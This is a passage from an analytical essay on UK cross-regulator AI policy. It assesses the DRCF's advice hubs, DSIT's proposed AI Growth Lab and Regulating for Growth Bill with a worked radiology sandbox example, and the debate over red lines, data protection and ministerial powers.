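The Hub's joint replies offered advice, which is much less than a joint decision. One participant made compliance software for financial advisers and asked whether it needed the FCA's authorisation. The FCA explained when authorisation was required and how to apply, and the ICO added advice on data protection. In Vallance's sandbox, the process would have ended with a decision on the licence. The DRCF did get regulators with different attitudes to risk to agree on a text, which Vallance's critics had doubted could be done. It found this difficult, and it acknowledged that "fully cohesive responses" were an ambition "yet to be realised".

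The Hub came closest on sharing lessons. Any firm can read the case studies, which cover problems other firms are likely to have. But the DRCF's report on the pilot mentions no rule that changed because of the Hub's work.

The DRCF would answer that firms needed advice more than they needed a test environment. On the day of the funding announcement, the DRCF (2023) wrote that innovators had consistently asked for easier access to joined-up, tailored support. The pilot partly supports this argument. In *Regulation isn't a roadblock*, the DRCF's chief executive, Jones (2025), reports that most of the firms it helped were still at the idea stage or in early development. Such firms would have had little to test on consumers. One participant told the DRCF that the advice had raised issues it hadn't known it "needed to ask about", which would have been slow and risky to discover through a live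 trial.

The argument is convincing for firms at that stage. It is less informative about firms with a finished product, since an advice service attracts firms that want advice. *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, welcomed the Hub but noted that fixed regulatory processes are often a poor fit for developers, who build, test and adapt quickly. It pointed to the ICO's sandbox and the FCA's AI Live Testing as ways for firms and regulators to work through problems in real time. CSES also recommended more than advice, and thought the best value would come from combining an improved Hub with other services, such as "regulatory sprints", which are short projects on a particular problem.

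### The Thematic Innovation Hub

In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which deals with one subject at a time. The first was agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and act without a person prompting each step. At the launch, the DRCF promised "tailored engagement and regulatory advice on priority topics" and invited views from industry, academia and civil society. In July, the DRCF (2025) had already announced plans for an online library of digital rules and policy with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office.

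By April 2026 the new hub had run a call for input, a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh. Participants included Salesforce and Skyscanner. *Key Takeaways from the DRCF Thematic Innovation Hub first series* (Jones, 2026) drew eight points from what firms said. Firms worried that AI agents act faster than people can check them, and suggested releasing new abilities in stages and monitoring them live. They thought an agent's permission to act should expire when its task is done, for example once it has secured a mortgage. They wanted regulators to base duties on a system's autonomy and the risk of its use. Small firms in particular wanted clearer guidance on data protection.

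This is useful material for regulators, but it differs from the service Business F used. The pilot has closed. The DRCF said in October 2025 that it would keep offering informal advice alongside the events, but Jones mentions no replies to individual firms or new case studies in her account of the first series. On that evidence, the new hub mainly gathers firms' views and no longer answers their specific questions. A firm that needs an answer from several regulators may again have to approach them one by one.

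Firms at the DRCF's events also suggested "cross-regulatory sandboxes" as one way to build public trust in AI agents, three years after Vallance recommended one.

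## Sandboxes that can suspend the law

The DRCF's regulators could set up the Hub without asking Parliament because its advice doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but they would need Parliament's consent to suspend a statutory rule. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without that consent, and the same limit applies to ministers and regulators today.

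How far a sandbox can suspend a rule depends on where the rule comes from. The FCA can waive its own rules, while the ICO enforces legislation that it cannot waive. Ministers write detailed regulations, known as secondary legislation, under powers that Acts of Parliament give them, and can usually amend them. But they can use each power only for the purposes of the Act, so a power to make safety rules may not allow them to exempt one company for a year as an experiment.

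### The AI Growth Lab

The government's solution is a general power to suspend or modify rules for approved firms. The idea goes back to a commitment to regulatory sandboxes in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, had been one of Vallance's two advisers in 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the commitment into a proposal in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from 21 October 2025 to 7 January 2026.

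DSIT accepted that much existing regulation works for AI, but objected to rules that assume a person will do the work or that a product won't change once it is on the market. The Lab would pick an issue, exempt chosen firms from the obstructive rules for a limited time, and supervise them as they used their products in the live market. If a trial went well, the Lab would recommend permanent changes. DSIT's candidates included AI help with environmental assessments for planning applications, and delivery robots, which are subject to road and pavement laws dating in part from 1835. This is close to the live testing Vallance had asked for, except that firms would not be freed from liability, since DSIT said customers would keep all their rights to redress.

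DSIT's evidence for the benefits is weak. It wrote that sandboxes "which make statutory modifications" can deliver exceptional economic returns, and cited the government's 40% figure for the FCA's sandbox. But that sandbox waives only the FCA's own rules, so the figure doesn't show the effect of suspending statutes. Citing a 2023 OECD report, DSIT also expected participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox. But regulators select promising firms, many of which investors might have backed anyway. DSIT's questionnaire was also skewed towards benefits. Respondents could say the Lab would make AI much easier to develop or adopt, somewhat easier, or no different, but they had no option for "harder".

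Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research network, replied that the evidence was mixed. Its researchers' opinions ranged from no effect to somewhat easier, and published studies varied too. It thought some of the disagreement might come from scepticism or confusion about the name "Growth Lab", and preferred the term "regulatory sandbox".

DSIT left open who would run the Lab, a question the UK government treated as central in *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*. In one model, the government would run a single Lab, and a committee of regulators would help design and monitor the trials. Firms would have one place to go, and DSIT thought this model would suit products used in many sectors. In the other, a regulator would lead each sandbox and form a consortium with others when a product crossed sectors. DSIT thought this would work better in heavily regulated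 fields that depend on the regulator's expertise.

If the government ran the Lab, the ministers who had set it up to promote growth would also judge whether its trials justified changing the law. Regulators are more detached but can be slow to act together, as the Hub's late replies showed. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) propose a third option, a statutory UK Innovation Office, because they think many regulators struggle with disruptive businesses. The office would oversee trials under modified rules in every sector and deliver reforms where the trials succeeded. Parliament could make such a body more independent than a government department, but it would take time to build. By July 2026 the government was saying that the Lab would bring several regulators together, but not who would be in charge.

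### The Regulating for Growth Bill

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced in her Mais Lecture in March 2026 that the government would legislate for the Lab. The King's Speech of 13 May, which set out the government's planned laws, included a Regulating for Growth Bill. By then ministers wanted power to relax rules temporarily across the whole economy, for medicines, self-navigating ships and defence technology as well as AI, according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). The Bill would also give leading regulators a stronger duty to consider growth, and let ministers issue "strategic steers" on what growth means in each field.

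The government published little about how the Lab would work. DSIT had promised a summary of the responses to its call for evidence. In May an MP asked whether it planned to publish a response, and on 5 June the government promised only "further details shortly" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The timetable has also been uncertain. Reeves said in June that the government would legislate for AI Growth Labs that autumn (tenpolicyupdates, *London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). In September her successor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). On 25 November, *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (Business Quarter, 2026) still described the Bill as "proposed". Anyone judging the powers therefore has to rely on the government's descriptions rather than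 legal text. Even after Parliament passes the Bill, ministers will have to legislate again for each sandbox before a firm can use it.

### A radiology trial, stage by stage

In July, the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) described the process for businesses. The process has nine stages, which are easiest to follow with one of DSIT's examples, AI that reads medical scans.

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations protect patients from unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. They create three legally accountable roles, whose work includes interpreting scans and reporting the results. Only identifiable, registered healthcare professionals can fill these roles. An AI system cannot be registered, so it can flag abnormalities or draft a report, but a person has to take responsibility for the result. The government has good reason to look at this rule. In the year before the King's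 Speech, nearly 750,000 imaging cases went more than four weeks without a report. Demand for imaging is growing by about 7% a year, while the government projects that the number of radiologists will grow by only 3.9% a year.

A trial of AI that reports scans by itself might go as follows:

1. Someone identifies the legal barrier, in this case the requirement for a registered professional.
2. The government legislates for a sandbox. Ministers might let approved AI systems report certain scans alone for a limited time.
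3. Businesses apply to take part.
4. Each business agrees the scope and safeguards. DSIT proposed writing these into a licence, which could, for instance, restrict the AI to chest X-rays at a few hospitals.
5. The business tests its system on real patients' scans.
6. Supervisors monitor the trial and can pause or stop it.
7. They evaluate the evidence, and the government decides whether to seek a permanent change in the law.
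8. The government announces the findings and any change.
9. The business can offer a successful system more widely.

A developer cannot apply until the government has chosen a problem and legislated for it, so a company with an unusual obstacle would first have to lobby for a sandbox. The ICO chooses projects by theme too, but it can change its themes without going to Parliament.

The trial would also have to replace the accountability that the suspended rule provides by making a named professional answerable for each result. If an unsupervised system missed a tumour, the patient could still seek compensation, but somebody would have to decide beforehand whether the hospital or the developer was responsible. The government cites research in which AI did better than 78–90% of radiologists on certain prediction tasks. That is good evidence of skill at those tasks, but a radiologist's report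 also has to cover anything else wrong in the image.

DSIT did not say whether firms would have to tell patients or customers they were in a trial, or let them refuse to take part. The ICO can already require sandbox participants to inform the people whose data they use, and a trial that removes a legal protection seems to need at least as much openness.

### What ministers could not suspend

DSIT proposed that the legislation specify which rules ministers could modify and the "red lines" they could never cross. It intended the red lines to protect consumers, safety, fundamental rights, workers and intellectual property.

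The radiology trial is hard to reconcile with this list because it would suspend part of the radiation regulations, which exist to keep patients safe. The trial can go ahead only if the red lines don't cover every safety rule, and Parliament would then need to decide which ones they cover. DSIT also complained that financial advisers must be able to explain their recommendations, which is often impossible with opaque AI models, but that requirement protects consumers.

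The government could avoid the problem by protecting outcomes instead of particular rules. Patients would have to be at least as safe as before, but a person would not have to read every scan. This would be sensible, but it is a weaker promise than never letting ministers modify a safety rule, because someone would have to judge in advance that an untried arrangement was safe enough.

Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked on 26 March 2026 whether safety obligations would be among the red lines. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the Lab would have built-in safeguards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026), which republishes the debate. In May, the briefing notes promised protections for consumers, workers and human rights, but did not repeat DSIT's full list. A business minister, Blair McDougall, separately confirmed that the government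 did not intend the powers to apply to intellectual property, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The July guidance promised to maintain "standards and protections" without naming any.

### Data protection and the ICO

None of these lists mentions data protection. It might count as a fundamental right, since the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but many data protection duties are more detailed than anything in the Convention. Ministers could treat all of data protection law as off limits, or only its core.

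Under DSIT's plan, Parliament would set the limits and ministers would modify particular rules by secondary legislation. The ICO acknowledged in July 2026 that it could not exempt a firm on its own authority. It might help supervise a trial, or lead one if the government chose regulator-run labs.

The ICO seems open to such exemptions. It has been planning its own experimentation regime since 2025, and was already working on options for legislation in January 2026. Its June statement on the Growth Lab (ICO, 2026) dealt only with the advisory version that the government launched that month. In the statement, William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, said the ICO wanted to "remove roadblocks" while ensuring respect for people's rights. He did not discuss whether ministers should be able to suspend data protection law.

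In Onfido's project, for example, a temporary exemption could have given the company certainty about labelling faces by origin, where the ICO could offer only a cautious opinion. A broad exemption might also have removed people's right to object, so a narrow one that allowed the labelling but kept that right would have been much easier to defend.

### Ministers' powers and permanent changes

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, welcomed the Lab in the March debate as "an excellent intervention". He pointed out that it would need primary legislation, as would a growing number of the government's other AI plans, and asked for a single cross-sector AI Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026). Earl Russell also wanted an AI Bill, with safety duties included. The Regulating for Growth Bill, as the government describes it, would meet neither request, because it offers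 ways to relax existing rules for AI but no general duties for developers. The government could answer that trials will reveal which rules need changing. That is a reasonable argument for running trials before changing the rules, but not for leaving out duties where the law has gaps.

The Bill would also shift power from Parliament to ministers. Parliament can amend an Act clause by clause, but it can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, and it rarely rejects any. DSIT defended the shift as faster, since ordinary reforms tend to take years. It asked whether people wanted parliamentary scrutiny, a statutory oversight committee or public reporting. For a short trial with a few firms, fairly light scrutiny seems acceptable, because the exemption expires and supervisors can end it early.

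Permanent changes are harder to justify in this way, since they affect everyone. DSIT was considering letting ministers make these by secondary legislation too, because if a trial ended before the law changed, a firm would have to withdraw a product that had just succeeded in the trial. But people who took no part in the trial would also need a chance to object, and Healey told ministers in September that public consultations are not always required.

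In Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Chris Carr gives the Bill a reasonably good chance of helping regulation adapt faster, but with "a big caveat" about whether the government can make sandbox changes permanent quickly. He also expects the Bill to make regulation more complex. Sandboxes would add complexity at least temporarily, because firms inside and outside them would follow different rules.

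Trials are also limited in how quickly they can show that a product is safe. Suppose an AI system makes a disastrous error once in every 10,000 scans. A trial of 3,000 scans would have about a 74% chance of containing no such error. For a 95% chance of containing at least one, the trial would need about 30,000 scans. Responsible AI UK wants sandboxes to produce "assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a technology is dependable enough for a specific use. This is a good proposal because the people running a trial would have to explain why their evidence was sufficient before ministers changed the law for everyone.

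The government insists that the Bill "is not about deregulation". It says that regulators must continue to put their core duties first, and that the Bill will not undermine consumer protections or workers' rights. That description fits a trial that replaces one safeguard with an equally effective one. But a trial could also lead ministers to abolish a requirement, and the King's Speech presented the Bill as a way to reduce the burden of unnecessary regulation. The government's separate target of cutting the administrative costs of regulation by 25% is easier to reconcile with its promise because, as Business Quarter notes, simpler reporting can save money while the underlying duties stay in force.

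### Advice before exemptions, again

Single-regulator sandboxes continue in the meantime. In the AI Airlock, for example, the MHRA is working with TORTUS, whose software listens to medical consultations and writes notes. They are looking at questions such as how developers can keep updating their models without endangering patients. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced scoping work on a sandbox for AI agents that defend computer networks.

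For products that involve several regulators, the government has again started with advice. On 8 June 2026, it announced an advisory AI Growth Lab in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The ICO, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers, and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, help developers understand the existing rules. Despite its name, the lab cannot modify or disapply legal requirements, which the government states "will remain the same".

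The UK government's *AI Growth Lab case studies* gives the example of a law firm that wants its AI tool to draw on old client files to help with conveyancing and family law. The firm has read each regulator's guidance but cannot tell how the requirements fit together, or what it must do before training a model on clients' data. It takes these questions to the ICO and the two regulators of lawyers. The Hub answered similar questions, but its involvement ended with a written reply. The new service will support its first 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026).

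Applications opened on 3 August and closed on 27 September, and the scheme is due to end in July 2027. Under the UK government's *AI Growth Lab* listing, participants get no funding, no "safe harbour" from enforcement and no letters of comfort, so they have less protection than firms in the ICO's own sandbox.
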